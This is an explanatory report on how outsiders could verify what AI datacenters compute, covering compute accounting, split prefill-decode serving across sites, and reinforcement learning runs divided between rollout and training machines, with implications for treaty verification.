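# Verifying what a datacenter is computing when training and inference are split across different machines

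## What a verifier would want to know about a datacenter

AI datacenters house thousands of accelerators, chips such as GPUs and TPUs that specialize in the arithmetic of neural networks. Operators use them for two broad kinds of work. Training changes a model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its behavior. Inference runs a finished model to produce outputs without changing its weights. Some laws and many proposed treaties depend on which kind of work is being done, or on how much computing a developer has used. Outsiders cannot easily observe either, and verification means giving them some way to check.

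Training and inference mostly run on the same hardware, which makes verification harder. The same accelerators can train a model in the morning and serve it to customers in the afternoon. The two kinds of work differ in their patterns of calculation, memory use and communication. Operators now split single jobs across different kinds of chip, separate clusters and sometimes distant sites, which also changes these patterns.

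### One training step and one request

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In one training step, the machines run a batch of text, often millions of tokens, through the model layer by layer. This forward pass predicts each next token, and the software scores how wrong the predictions were. The backward pass then goes through the layers in reverse and calculates how a small change to each weight would alter the error. The result is the gradient, which has one number for each weight. An update rule uses the gradient to adjust the weights slightly before the next step.

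The forward pass takes about two floating-point operations (FLOP) per weight per token, one multiplication and one addition, and the backward pass takes about four. Training a model with N weights on D tokens therefore takes roughly 6 × N × D operations. If the model uses only some of its weights for each token, N counts only those active weights. With 100 billion weights and 10 trillion tokens, the total is 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. A cluster of 2,000 accelerators, each sustaining 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, would take about three months.

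Training stores a gradient and some running averages alongside each weight, commonly 16 bytes in all. That comes to 1.6 terabytes in this example, several times what one accelerator holds, so developers spread each copy of the model over many chips. They then run many copies in parallel, each on a different share of the batch. The machines must combine their gradients before updating the weights so that the copies stay identical, a process called gradient synchronization. The gradient here is 200 gigabytes at two bytes per number, and ordinary training repeats the exchange at every step, typically every few seconds or tens of seconds. Low-communication methods such as DiLoCo let groups of machines synchronize with each other less often than every step.

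An inference request has two phases. In prefill, the model reads the whole prompt at once. The chips can fetch each weight from memory once and use it on thousands of tokens, so arithmetic speed is the limit. Prefill also produces the KV cache, which holds a key vector and a value vector for every token at every layer. The model uses these to relate each new token to the earlier ones. In decode, the model writes the answer one token at a time. Each token depends on the last, so the chips have to fetch the weights and the cache again for every token, and they do very little arithmetic with what they fetch. If the 100 billion weights take one byte each and the memory delivers 4 terabytes per second, fetching them takes 25 milliseconds per token. Operators process many users' requests together so that each fetch of the weights serves all of them, but each request has its own cache, and memory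 speed usually remains the limit.

The answer is only a few bytes per token, compared with 200 gigabytes of gradients in training, and several verification methods try to exploit this difference. But training and inference are harder to distinguish than these figures suggest. Prefill is nearly the same computation as the forward half of a training step. In disaggregated serving, where prefill and decode run on separate machines, the KV cache has to cross the network, so inference also produces heavy traffic. In reinforcement learning, a model learns from outputs it has generated, so much of the training consists of inference.

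### From chip to building

An accelerator usually shares a server with several others and an ordinary processor that directs them. Servers stack in a rack, a cabinet about two meters tall. A pod is a group of accelerators connected by very fast links so that software can treat them as one unit. It may fill a single rack, as in the 72-accelerator systems that Nvidia introduced in 2024, or many racks, as with Google's TPUs. A datacenter building holds multiple pods.

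Operators use copper cables for the shortest distances because they are cheap and don't require converting the signal, but at these data rates the signal fades within a few meters. For longer distances, operators use optical fiber, with a device at each end that converts between electrical pulses and light. Bandwidth also drops with distance. In those Nvidia systems, an accelerator can send about 900 gigabytes per second to others in its rack and about 50 gigabytes per second to the rest of the building.

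Edge ("north-south") traffic crosses the datacenter's boundary and includes prompts, answers, new data and copies of models. Internal ("east-west") traffic moves between machines inside. A verifier who watches only the edge will see little of a training run that stays within one building, though a run that spans several sites has to send its synchronization traffic over the edge. Watching the internal links could reveal almost everything, including the operator's most valuable secrets.

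### Four claims to check

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) borrows the terms "prover" and "verifier" from computer security. The prover, which runs the datacenter or governs the country where it is located, tries to show that it is following the rules. The verifier, which may be a government body or a third party, tries to determine whether that is true. In a treaty between two states, each would be both prover and verifier.

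The prover first declares which large clusters it owns and what it is using them for. In the scheme Baker and colleagues describe, the report on use would include model weights, data and training code, with technical protections against leaks. The verifier can then test these claims. Without a declaration, the verifier's job is much harder. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) notes that it is very difficult to classify workloads reliably from data about hardware use, even when nobody is hiding anything.

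A verifier might want to check any of four claims:

1. The operator is not training a large model.
2. The operator runs only the models it has declared.
3. The operator's total computing stays under a limit.
4. The declaration leaves out no chips.

A datacenter can comply with one rule while breaking another. If it only runs inference, it satisfies a ban on large training runs, yet it may be serving a model that nobody has evaluated. To rule that out, the verifier has to link outputs to particular weights, which takes much more detailed evidence than checking whether training is happening. To check a compute limit, the verifier doesn't need to know which model is running, but it does need a trustworthy total of the compute used at every site that contributes to the same project.

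Baker and colleagues divide the problem differently. They ask whether declared work is what the prover says it is, whether that work obeys the rules, whether declared clusters do anything undeclared, and whether undeclared clusters exist. Only the last question matches a claim on the list almost exactly. Confirming the absence of a large training run, for instance, requires answering nearly all of their questions, because a prover could disguise the run as something else, fit it into unreported hours, or do it in another building.

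Their division is useful for finding weak points. A prover who wants to cheat will choose the route with the lowest chance of detection, so a regime that would catch a false declaration nine times in ten but a hidden cluster only three times in ten has about a three in ten chance of catching that prover. Baker and colleagues also point out that small violations in different places can add up to a large one. A prover might do just under the permitted amount of unreported work in declared clusters and the same amount again in hidden ones. To prevent this, they suggest setting the threshold for each part at half the overall threshold.

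Three of the four claims are negative (no large training, no undeclared models, no missing chips), and the compute limit also becomes negative once a verifier asks whether the total leaves anything out. Harack and colleagues stress that this makes the burden of proof uneven. A state can prove it has an AI capability by demonstrating it, but needs a lot of evidence of different kinds to show that it lacks one or that no team anywhere is working on it.

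Computing power is finite, so if the verifier knows how many chips exist and can account for most of what they did, only the remainder is available for anything forbidden. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) expresses the same idea in chip-hours. The operator tries to show that too few unverified chip-hours remain for a violation.

The argument is sound, but it requires records that account for nearly all of a site's capacity. A site with 100,000 accelerators of the kind in the example above has nine million accelerator-days in three months. The training run of 174,000 accelerator-days would fit into two percent of them, so records that account for 97 percent of the site's capacity would still leave room for it. Harack and colleagues also concede that secret chip production would make an account based on known chips misleading.

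Splitting training across sites makes verification harder. Scher and Thiergart expect cheating under a ban to take the form of highly distributed training, with sites of perhaps 5,000 chips each contributing to one large run, and they conclude that verifiers may have to monitor even relatively small datacenters. Harack and colleagues make the deliberately pessimistic assumption that developers will be able to train large models across many sites with minimal loss of efficiency. If they are right, inspecting a single datacenter can at most show whether it is contributing to a large training run, but it can't rule out a run elsewhere.

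### A prover with secrets

The prover in this literature signs the agreement, files its declarations and lets inspectors in, but it may also be cheating with the resources of a state. Scher and Thiergart frame their work around how the United States and China could each check the other's compliance with a bilateral agreement, and they assume that attempts to defeat the checks will come from well-funded government programs. A method that works on a cloud provider's ordinary customers may fail against a prover that can rewrite software, open up hardware and design a workload to resemble a different one.

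The equipment does not have to be impossible to defeat, however. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) argues for a standard closer to that of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects civilian nuclear sites. Under this standard, tampering should leave evidence, even if nobody can prevent it. Baker and colleagues point out that a verifier can also presume a violation when a prover will not cooperate, as happens in nuclear inspections.

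An honest prover has good reasons to limit inspectors' access. Anyone who copies the model weights has the product. Training methods and users' data are also sensitive, and a military may not want a rival to know where its chips are. Harack and colleagues call this the transparency-security tradeoff and give precedents. Saddam Hussein obstructed United Nations inspectors partly because he feared they would expose the apparatus that protected his regime. The Biological Weapons Convention has no formal verification protocol, and one of the main reasons is that effective checks might have revealed civilian biotechnology firms' trade secrets.

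The tradeoff is more severe when a check reveals more than its answer. Harack and colleagues observe that a mechanism that revealed only compliance might avoid the tradeoff altogether. Much of the technical work aims to do this by running the test inside hardware that both sides trust and releasing only the verdict. The verifier also needs to keep the test questions secret, since a prover who can read them in advance can prepare for them. In a later essay, *AI Verification* (2026), Harack presents such tools as a way to make AI governance credible without forcing states or firms to expose their secrets.

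### Where things stood in late 2026

The United States and China, the two states whose agreement would matter most, have begun to talk about AI, but the talks have stayed well short of inspections. Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI guardrails earlier in 2026 and signed nothing, according to Stan's *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* (2026). After a summit in Washington in September, both governments announced a channel for AI-related incidents and a dialogue on AI planned for November, according to Fortune's *China and the U.S. agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026). The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that on November 10 the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said he also expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models.

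Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen that month. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). More than a week after the meeting, neither government had explained how this would work, as Udinmwen noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026).

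None of these announcements, as reported, lets one country check what the other's datacenters are computing. On the public record to early December 2026, no international agreement in force requires such a check. Ansari surveyed domestic rules in April 2026 and found that the European Union, the United States and the United Kingdom had all relied on compute figures that developers report themselves, and that none had set up an independent technical means of verifying them. The EU's AI Act attaches extra duties to general-purpose models whose training compute exceeds a threshold in FLOP. The Trump administration revoked the American reporting order in January 2025, and the British scheme is voluntary.

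*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a more ambitious design, in which a coalition led by the United States and China would cap the scale of training, track AI chips and verify how their owners use them. Past treaties give some reason to think that such a deal would have to wait for verification tools. As Harack and colleagues recount, states did not agree to the Chemical Weapons Convention until they had worked out how to verify it, which took decades. They accepted the Biological Weapons Convention without a way to verify it, partly because the great powers doubted that secret violations would seriously threaten them. Governments that regard advanced AI as decisive for their security are unlikely to be as unconcerned about secret violations of an AI agreement.

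In July 2025, Harack and colleagues judged that rules on datacenter computing could not be verified with what was then available, but could be after five years of serious effort. Baker and colleagues are similarly hopeful about the long run, but they expect provers to be able to get around checks that rely on chips or monitoring devices until research has made substantial progress. Scher and Thiergart put more weight on physical access, which they argue can often substitute for technology that is not ready. Inspectors would count the chips and install cameras to check that they stay in place. This would help to show that no declared chips have left the building, but not what the chips are computing.

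## Moonshot's split serving: prompts read in one cluster, answers written in another

A count of the chips in a building is harder to interpret when the building does only part of each job. *Prefill-as-a-Service* (April 2026), a paper from Tsinghua University and Moonshot AI, the Beijing company that makes the Kimi models, describes splitting inference this way. One cluster only reads long prompts. It sends each prompt's KV cache over ordinary Ethernet to a second cluster, possibly in another region, which writes the answer.

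### Why operators separate the two phases

Prefill needs fast arithmetic and decode needs fast memory, so a chip with both has idle capacity in either phase. The phases also interfere with each other on a shared chip. A prompt of several hundred thousand tokens can freeze the answers of dozens of other users for seconds, according to *高端GPU一卡难求！清华团队联手国产芯破局，推理性能暴涨3倍* (2026), an article on the Chinese news portal 凤凰网. Many operators therefore split their accelerators into a prefill pool and a decode pool. Asgar, Nguyen and colleagues report in *Splitting LLM inference across different hardware platforms* that Splitwise, an early system, achieved 2.35 times the throughput for the same money.

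The drawback is that every cache now has to cross the network. *HBM Is Not All You Need* (2026) gives a cache size of about 2 gigabytes for an 8,000-token prompt to Qwen3-32B, a fairly small model. The prompt itself is a few tens of kilobytes of text. Sending the cache over a link of 100 gigabits per second (Gbps) takes 100 to 200 milliseconds, which few users would notice. But a busy prefill pool finishes prompts continuously, and if the caches can't leave as fast as the chips produce them, the chips have to wait. So operators have mostly kept both pools in one datacenter, on a network that lets machines write directly into each other's memory at hundreds of Gbps.

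### How fast a model produces cache

The Moonshot and Tsinghua researchers measure the problem with a quantity they call KV throughput:

KV throughput = cache size ÷ prefill time

KV throughput is the average rate at which one instance (a group of GPUs that holds one copy of the model) produces cache while it reads prompts back to back. The outgoing link has to carry at least that much. One of Moonshot's internal models has a trillion weights and runs on eight H200s, a type of Nvidia GPU. It reads a 32,000-token prompt in 1.84 seconds and produces a cache of about 735 megabytes, or 5.9 gigabits, so its KV throughput is 3.2 Gbps.

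The researchers also measured six public models on eight H200s. These are the results for four of them, in Gbps:

| Prompt length (tokens) | MiniMax-M2.5 (full attention) | Qwen3-235B (full attention) | Qwen3.5-397B (hybrid) | Ring-2.5-1T (hybrid) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 4.94 | 4.12 | 4.13 | 7.27 |
| 8,000 | 32.87 | 22.42 | 6.28 | 4.47 |
| 32,000 | 59.93 | 33.35 | 8.25 | 2.59 |
| 128,000 | 47.82 | 21.50 | 7.47 | 1.46 |

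The difference comes mostly from attention, the part of the model that uses the cached keys and values. With full attention, the cache at every layer grows in proportion to the prompt's length. Linear attention replaces the cache with a fixed-size state that the model updates as it processes the prompt. Sliding-window attention keeps only the most recent tokens. Hybrid models use one of these two methods in most layers and full attention in the rest. Ring-2.5-1T has seven linear layers for each full one, so only an eighth of its layers have a growing cache. A compressed format shrinks the cache of those layers another 4.5 times, and the researchers put the combined reduction at roughly 36-fold.

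The advantage disappears on short prompts. At 1,000 tokens, Ring produces cache faster than either full-attention model, presumably because its fixed-size states take up the same space however short the prompt is. As prompts get longer, the time to read them grows faster than the cache, so the ratio falls. A model can also get a low ratio because it reads slowly. Ring has about four times as many weights as MiniMax-M2.5, so the 23-fold gap between them at 32,000 tokens does not isolate the effect of attention. The two Qwen models are closer in size, and the gap between them is fourfold.

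The researchers calculate the bandwidth a whole cluster needs by multiplying the KV throughput per instance by the number of instances. A prefill cluster of 512 H200s holds 64 instances of eight GPUs. With MiniMax-M2.5 and prompts of 32,000 tokens, it would send 64 × 59.93 Gbps, or 3.8 terabits per second (Tbps), which is far too much for an ordinary link between datacenters. With Ring it would send about 170 Gbps, which a leased line can carry. At 128,000 tokens, Ring's requirement drops below 100 Gbps. The paper also gives a figure of about 1.8 Tbps for a datacenter of 10,000 GPUs, but that matches Ring's rate for the longest prompts. At 32,000 tokens, the same calculation gives 3.2 Tbps.

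### The case study

In their case study, the researchers used 32 H200s as the prefill cluster and 64 H20s as the local cluster, connected at about 100 Gbps. Nvidia made the H20 GPU for the Chinese market. It does arithmetic much more slowly than the H200 but has fast memory. Short prompts stay in the local cluster, which has its own prefill machines. Prompts with more than 19,400 tokens of new text, about half of all requests, go to the H200s. These average 44,000 tokens.

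The slowest stage limits the whole system. The H200s can read 1.61 long prompts per second, and since long prompts make up 49.6 percent of requests, they can support about 3.24 requests per second overall. The local prefill machines support about the same number because the researchers chose the prompt-length cutoff to balance the two. The decode machines could handle 3.91. The system therefore serves 3.24 requests per second, against 2.11 for a homogeneous baseline of 96 H20s, and this 54 percent gain is the paper's headline result. Sending every prompt to the H200s, with no cutoff, gains only 16 percent.

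The 54 percent gain is for equal numbers of GPUs, but H200s cost more. At equal cost, the gain is about 15 percent. The researchers calculated both figures by timing each phase on real chips and putting the timings into a formula that assumes steady traffic. The load on the link, which averages 13 Gbps, is probably more important for verification. That is about one gigabyte for each prompt sent away, and it leaves most of the link free.

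Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *PDD*, tested a different design on hardware in two datacenters linked at only 20 Gbps. AI agents send back nearly the same long context at every turn, so if the decode site keeps the old cache, only the new part has to be sent. In their workload the decode site already held 90 percent of the average prompt, which cut the required bandwidth up to tenfold. When a prompt is mostly new and its cache is slow to arrive, a few GPUs at the prefill site begin the answer and the decode site finishes it. The system used 344 H100s for prefill and these first tokens, and 256 H200s for the rest. It served 32 to 38 percent more requests per unit of cost than 704 H100s in one datacenter. The team calls the results preliminary, but they suggest that serving across sites isn't limited to hybrid models.

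### Chips for one phase

In 2025, Nvidia announced Rubin CPX, a chip specifically for prefill. Lockwood explains in *Rubin CPX* that it had GDDR7 memory instead of the faster kind in most AI accelerators, because arithmetic limits prefill. Nvidia had removed the chip from its roadmap by March 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia removes Rubin CPX accelerators from its roadmap* (2026). A month later, the Moonshot paper still cited the chip as a sign of where hardware was heading.

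Nvidia's decode product, the Groq 3 LPX rack, holds data in very fast on-chip memory and was in full production by August 2026. Its first customers are Nebius, CoreWeave and SpaceXAI, according to Techzine's *Nvidia expands Vera Rubin with Groq 3 LPX for agents*. Nvidia says its Rubin GPUs process the context and the LPX racks speed up decode, but the GPUs help with decode too. According to Nvidia's product page, both kinds of chip jointly compute every layer of the model.

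Cerebras, which builds processors the size of a whole silicon wafer, had a mixed-vendor system in production by November. Talpade (2026), in *Cerebras launches disaggregated inference*, reports that AMD GPUs read the prompts and Cerebras's CS-3 systems write the answers, with five times the throughput per megawatt of CS-3s alone. Cerebras measured this itself, for one model on one afternoon. It plans to deploy such systems across hundreds of megawatts by the end of 2027. On December 1 NVIDIA (2026) announced a similar pairing of its GB300 racks with the CS-3, and installation at customers' sites had already begun. Intel and SambaNova are at an earlier stage, with a demonstration that Peddie (2026) describes in *Intel and SambaNova split inference workloads*. Intel GPUs read the prompts and SambaNova processors write the answers, and standard Ethernet connects them.

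Google presented Ironwood, its 2025 TPU generation, as a chip for inference, but customers can also train models on it.

Huawei divides its Ascend 950 line by phase, with the 950PR for prefill and recommendation systems and the 950DT for decode and training. The 950PR went on sale in March 2026, according to TrendForce's *Huawei Debuts Atlas 350 on Ascend 950PR with In-house HBM* (2026). The first cluster of 950DTs began operating in November, according to ServerNews' *Huawei представила первый «экспортный» ИИ-кластер на базе ускорителей Ascend 950DT* (2026). Huawei plans to follow them with the 960DT and 960PR in 2027, according to AsiaOne's *China's Huawei sets 2027 launch for new AI chips* (2026).

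The shortage of high-end GPUs in China is another reason for operators there to mix chips. In November, the Chinese chipmaker Hygon and the software firm Qingcheng published a white paper describing a design that runs prefill on Hygon's accelerators and reserves high-end GPUs for decode. According to 凤凰网, they report more than three times the performance of high-end GPUs alone for the same investment.

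It is hard to say how common any of this is, and nobody seems to have published a count. *Prefill-as-a-Service* calls disaggregation the standard architecture for large-scale serving. *ARK* (2026) notes that two industry-led serving frameworks, Nvidia's Dynamo and llm-d, treat it as a central principle. *Inside the Disaggregated Architecture Serving LLM Inference* (2026), a Cerebras engineer's talk at QCon San Francisco, attributes it to "the largest AI providers". Moonshot and Cerebras both have a stake in the idea. Splitting the phases within one datacenter is probably routine for the largest operators. Mixing vendors is much newer. In 2025, Asgar and colleagues found that most systems still ran both phases on Nvidia GPUs. The evidence for splitting a request between distant sites comes mainly from the two papers above.

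### What an inspector would see

Heavy traffic inside a datacenter is no longer good evidence of training. *An Optical KV Cache Network for Disaggregated LLM Serving* (2026) analyzed a week of records from one application at Alibaba and found that moving the caches took a median of 1.10 times as long as the prefill that computed them. The volume of traffic can also be as high as in training. Each GPU in the MiniMax example sends out about 0.9 gigabytes per second. Gradient synchronization in the 100-billion-weight training run from the previous section would require roughly 0.6 gigabytes per second per chip, if each copy of the model occupied 64 chips and a step took ten seconds.

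The traffic patterns still differ, because gradients move among all the copies of a model at regular intervals, while a cache moves one way, from one group of machines to another, each time a prompt has been read. *ARK* points out that the destination, size and starting time of each transfer are fixed once prefill ends. A verifier who knows the declared model and the length of a prompt could therefore calculate how large the cache should be and compare that with the traffic on the link. Reuse of old caches complicates the calculation, because only the new part is sent. A match in size also wouldn't prove that the data was cache, since a prover could send gradients in chunks of the same size. A 100 Gbps link bought for Moonshot's kind of serving could carry that run's entire 200-gigabyte gradient in 16 seconds, which is why this design conflicts with proposals to cap bandwidth between groups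 of chips.

One request also leaves traces at two sites. The prefill site has the prompt and a large outgoing transfer, while the answer is at the decode site, so an inspector with access to only one site can't check the request from start to finish. In the design of Wang and colleagues, even the answer may be split, with the first tokens coming from one site and the rest from the other. To rerun such a request, a verifier would need matching records from both sites, plus the earlier text if part of the cache dates from previous turns of the conversation. One declaration may not cover both sites if they are in different countries or belong to different companies.

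The two pools differ in power draw and traffic. A prefill-only pool takes in text, keeps its arithmetic units busy, and sends out a lot of data but hardly any answers. From outside, it would look much like a site contributing to a distributed training run. A decode-only pool does little arithmetic relative to the amount of memory it reads, which training would be unlikely to explain. A declaration of which phase each pool runs would therefore give the verifier a specific claim to test.

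The type of chip is weaker evidence. Huawei sells the same chip for decode and for training, so an inspector who looked for training hardware only on the prefill side would search the wrong pool. In the Hygon scheme, too, the high-end GPUs are on the decode side. NVIDIA advertises that operators of its system with Cerebras can move GPUs between prefill and other workloads as demand changes. Moonshot's scheduler periodically switches machines in the local cluster between prefill and decode, so an operator's declaration of which machines do what could soon be out of date.

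## Reinforcement learning split between generating machines and training machines

Operators also divide reinforcement learning between groups of machines. Most of the accelerators in such a run may do nothing but generate rollouts, the outputs that the model learns from. These accelerators can be on a different continent from the ones that update the weights.

### One step of a run

*INTELLECT-3* (2025), a technical report from the company Prime Intellect, describes a run of this kind. At each step, the generating machines took 256 problems in mathematics, coding and other subjects and made 16 attempts at each, which gave 4,096 rollouts. A grader then scored every attempt, comparing the final answer with the known one for mathematics problems and running tests for code.

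A score matters only relative to the other attempts at the same problem. Suppose a right answer scores 1, a wrong one scores 0, and 4 of the 16 attempts are right. The average is 0.25, so each right attempt is 0.75 above it and each wrong attempt is 0.25 below. If all 16 attempts are right, none is above average and the model has nothing to learn from them, so the software discards them. The training machines run forward and backward passes over the remaining attempts and adjust the weights to make the tokens of right attempts more likely and those of wrong attempts less likely. The new weights then go to the generating machines.

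If generation and training strictly alternated, each group of machines would sit idle while the other worked. Prime Intellect ran both groups at once. Its generators paused briefly to load new weights, then continued their half-finished answers, so several versions of the model could write parts of one rollout. The software discarded any rollout that involved more than eight versions. A step took about 1,500 seconds with these mid-answer updates and more than twice as long without them.

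Training and generation suit different hardware. Training machines have to exchange gradients constantly, while generating machines don't need to communicate with each other. *AReaL-Hex* (2025) points out that the two jobs also differ in how much arithmetic and memory bandwidth they use, so they suit clusters of mixed GPUs. Prime Intellect, however, used one cluster with one type of chip for INTELLECT-3. Of its 60 servers, each with eight H200s, 16 did the training and 44 generated rollouts.

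### Runs across several sites

The company had spread an earlier run much more widely. *INTELLECT-2* (Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues, 2025) describes training a 32-billion-weight model with a trusted cluster computing the updates and volunteers' machines around the world generating the rollouts. About every 22 minutes, the cluster processed a batch of 4,096 rollouts in eight successive updates and released new weights. Relay servers took 14 minutes on average to send the 62-gigabyte file to the volunteers, who kept generating with older weights in the meantime. Trusted machines checked the volunteers' rollouts by recomputing parts of them. Other methods are less tolerant of old weights. *Train High, Ship Low* (2026) notes that distillation, in which a model learns from a stronger one, often needs samples from the current weights.

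Composer 2, a coding model from Cursor, is a commercial example. It has 1.04 trillion weights, of which 32 billion are active for each token. According to the *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), the run used GPUs in three regions and ordinary processors in four. The ordinary processors hosted the virtual machines in which the model edited and tested code. Another company, Fireworks AI, ran the rollout inference on clusters in the United States and Europe. After every training step, Cursor's machines uploaded the changes in the weights to shared cloud storage, and each rollout cluster downloaded them and rebuilt the new model, so no rollout cluster needed a direct connection to the training site.

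It isn't clear how many developers work this way. Ruan, Luo and colleagues (2026) argue in *AuroraRL* that Cursor had to spread its run across regions because no single region could hold it. Prime Intellect returned to one cluster for INTELLECT-3, which suggests that smaller runs have a choice.

### How much of the work is generation

Generation's share of a reinforcement learning run depends heavily on whether it is measured in GPUs or elapsed time. Generating machines made up 73 percent of the GPUs in the INTELLECT-3 run. *NeMo-DCR* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) puts rollouts at over 70 percent of the elapsed time in runs where the model works as an agent. In an experiment in *PEARL* (2026), rollouts took 81.8 percent of the time even with four times as many GPUs as training.

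Generation accounts for a much smaller share of the operations than of the chip time, because decode occupies the chips for many hours with relatively few operations. *Agentic ESOpt* (2026) counts two operations per weight to generate a token and six to train on it, as the first section does. If the run trains on everything it generates, generation is a quarter of the total operations. Epoch AI allows for this difference in its cost estimates by assuming that chips reach 5 to 20 percent of their peak speed in reinforcement learning, compared with 15 to 35 percent in pre-training, the initial training on large amounts of text.

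Jaghouar and colleagues report that INTELLECT-2 spent about 4.5 times as many FLOP on inference as on training. By the accounting above, the volunteers would have had to generate 13 or 14 tokens for each one the cluster trained on. The team said that only a small subset of rollouts carries a strong learning signal, but that is still a lot of waste. The figure may reflect the capacity of the volunteers' machines rather than the computing they actually did. For a limit on total computing, it matters a great deal whether rollouts account for 25 or 80 percent of a run.

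### Weight updates compared with gradients

A full set of new weights is as large as the model. Jiang and colleagues found that sending a trillion-weight model between two Amazon cloud regions takes 87.5 minutes. Even for an 8-billion-weight model, Ruan and colleagues put the transfer at 128 seconds over a 1 Gbps link, almost three times the 45 seconds the generating machines need to produce a batch of rollouts.

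Developers get around this by sending only the weights that have changed, which are few. The generating machines usually store weights in bfloat16, a 16-bit format with two to three significant digits. Hugging Face's *Shipping a Trillion Parameters With a Hub Bucket* (2026) explains that an update is lost to rounding if it is smaller than about 1/256 of the weight. For a typical weight of 0.019, that threshold is about 0.00007. One step of reinforcement learning changes the weight by roughly 0.000003, less than a twentieth of the threshold. The training machines can keep a more precise copy in which these small changes add up, and the bfloat16 value changes once the more precise value crosses a rounding boundary.

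Jiang and colleagues measured six models and found that 0.6 to 1.2 percent of the stored values changed per step. Ruan and colleagues found up to 2.6 percent. They note that pre-training makes updates about a hundred times larger, so the method is much less useful there. Their system trained models of up to 14 billion weights across up to four regions and came within 9 percent of the speed of an ideal single-datacenter setup.

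Fireworks AI's *Frontier RL Is Cheaper Than You Think* reports that the average update in a sample setup was about 22 gigabytes, or 1.98 percent of the full 1.1-terabyte model. Cursor's updates were smaller, at "a handful of gigabytes".

The table compares this with gradient synchronization for the 100-billion-weight model from the first section. The figures are for one copy of the gradient or the weights per transfer, with an assumed step every ten seconds for ordinary training and every 1,500 seconds, as in INTELLECT-3, for reinforcement learning.

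| What crosses the link | Size of each transfer | Transfers per hour | Total per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradients at every step | 200 GB | 360 | 72 TB |
| Full weights to one rollout site | 200 GB | 2.4 | 480 GB |
| Changed weights only (2 percent) | 4 GB | 2.4 | about 10 GB |

Sending full weights takes 1/150 of the traffic that gradients would, and sending only the changes takes about 1/7,500. The changes average about 21 megabits per second. The KV caches in Moonshot's case study in the previous section averaged 13 gigabits per second, about 600 times as much. Operators also send a full copy of the weights periodically so that new machines can join. With the 94 percent overall saving that Fireworks AI reports, the total would be about 29 gigabytes per hour.

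The difference is smaller when the trainer makes several updates per broadcast but updates less often than in ordinary training. INTELLECT-2 sent about 170 gigabytes per hour to each recipient, whereas synchronizing gradients at each of its eight updates per batch would have required about 1.35 terabytes per hour.

The generating machines send little data back to the training machines. For example, 4,096 rollouts averaging 10,000 tokens, at four bytes per token, would total 164 megabytes. Composer 2's generators had to return more, because the trainer also needed a record of which parts of the model had processed each token.

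These savings apply only to the link between the sites. The training machines still have to combine their gradients at every update, so their site keeps the heavy internal traffic of ordinary training.

### Do rollouts count as training?

On a narrow definition, training means updating weights, and a machine that only generates rollouts is doing inference. Engineers mostly use this definition. Jaghouar and colleagues, for example, compare "training" with "inference" even though both went into producing the same model. A broader definition counts all computing a developer does in order to train, including generating rollouts and synthetic data (text that one model writes for another to learn from). The European Commission's July 2025 guidelines lean toward the broader definition and count synthetic data generation toward training compute, according to PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds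 in new regulatory guidelines*.

The case for the narrow definition is partly practical, since it describes something the hardware physically does. One can also reasonably object to counting synthetic data because developers discard much of it, so the computing used to generate it may have little connection to the finished model. That objection is weaker for rollouts, because a developer generates them for one run and even the discarded ones help show which problems are worth training on.

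The narrow definition has a serious weakness when the rule is a compute limit. By the team's own figures, it would have covered less than a fifth of the INTELLECT-2 run. It also gives developers a reason to shift work from updates to generation. *sGPO* (2026) does this for efficiency. It uses some inference to find problems that are too easy or too hard for the model, then skips them in training. The model reaches the same accuracy with fewer operations overall, and the reduction is in the updates, which a narrow rule would count. A developer could also keep the number of updates fixed and generate many more rollouts to choose from.

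### What each definition requires a verifier to see

Under the narrow definition, the verifier looks for backward passes, the extra memory that training needs, and gradient synchronization, all of which are at the training site. In the Composer 2 arrangement, Fireworks AI could truthfully declare that its rollout clusters ran only inference, and that would satisfy the verifier.

Applying the broad definition requires knowing where the outputs went. A machine does the same calculation whether its answer goes to a customer or to a trainer, so measurements of the chip can't distinguish the two. Jiang and colleagues note that rollouts can run on idle GPUs from a serving fleet. A machine used this way may switch between serving customers and generating rollouts within a day. An operator could also save the answers it gave to customers and decide months later to train on them.

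The pattern of weight deliveries is more informative. A company serving customers has little reason to replace its model every 25 minutes, but a rollout site needs frequent updates to keep up with the trainer. A verifier who could open an update would also see that it changed only about 1 percent of the weights, spread over the whole model, which fits reinforcement learning much better than the release of a new model.

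Some of the necessary records already exist for engineering reasons. INTELLECT-2's volunteers computed a checksum, a short digital fingerprint, of each new set of weights and compared it with the trainer's. If both sites had to keep such records, a verifier could match them to establish which version of the weights each rollout site was running and when. As with split serving, the verifier would need access to both sites and declarations from both companies.

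Counting the rollouts is harder than finding them. The trainer may have records of only the rollouts it received, so the verifier would need the generating site's records to count those that the software discarded before they reached the trainer. Rollout sites also generate other output. Prime Intellect used the same machines to test the model during the run, and it ran a second model to recheck answers that the grader had marked wrong. A broad rule would have to specify whether testing and grading count. If a developer divided a run between monitored and unmonitored sites, neither definition would give the verifier a complete total.

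Ansari warns that the distinction between training and inference may stop being a reliable basis for governance. Models increasingly gain ability by computing for longer when they answer, and fine-tuning is becoming more powerful, so a rule that covers only the original training misses a growing share of what makes a model capable. Software can currently distinguish training from inference by their patterns of hardware use, but Ansari expects this to get harder if the patterns converge. Split reinforcement learning creates a different problem, because a rollout site could look exactly like inference and a classifier would be correct to label it that way.

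As a partial answer, Ansari points to FlexHEG, a proposed tamper-resistant processor that would sit beside an AI chip and account for its operations. In principle, it could prove that the chip had not done something, such as training. The design is at an early stage, and even a perfect version would not settle the dispute about rollouts, because proof that a site computed no gradients would not show who trained on its outputs.

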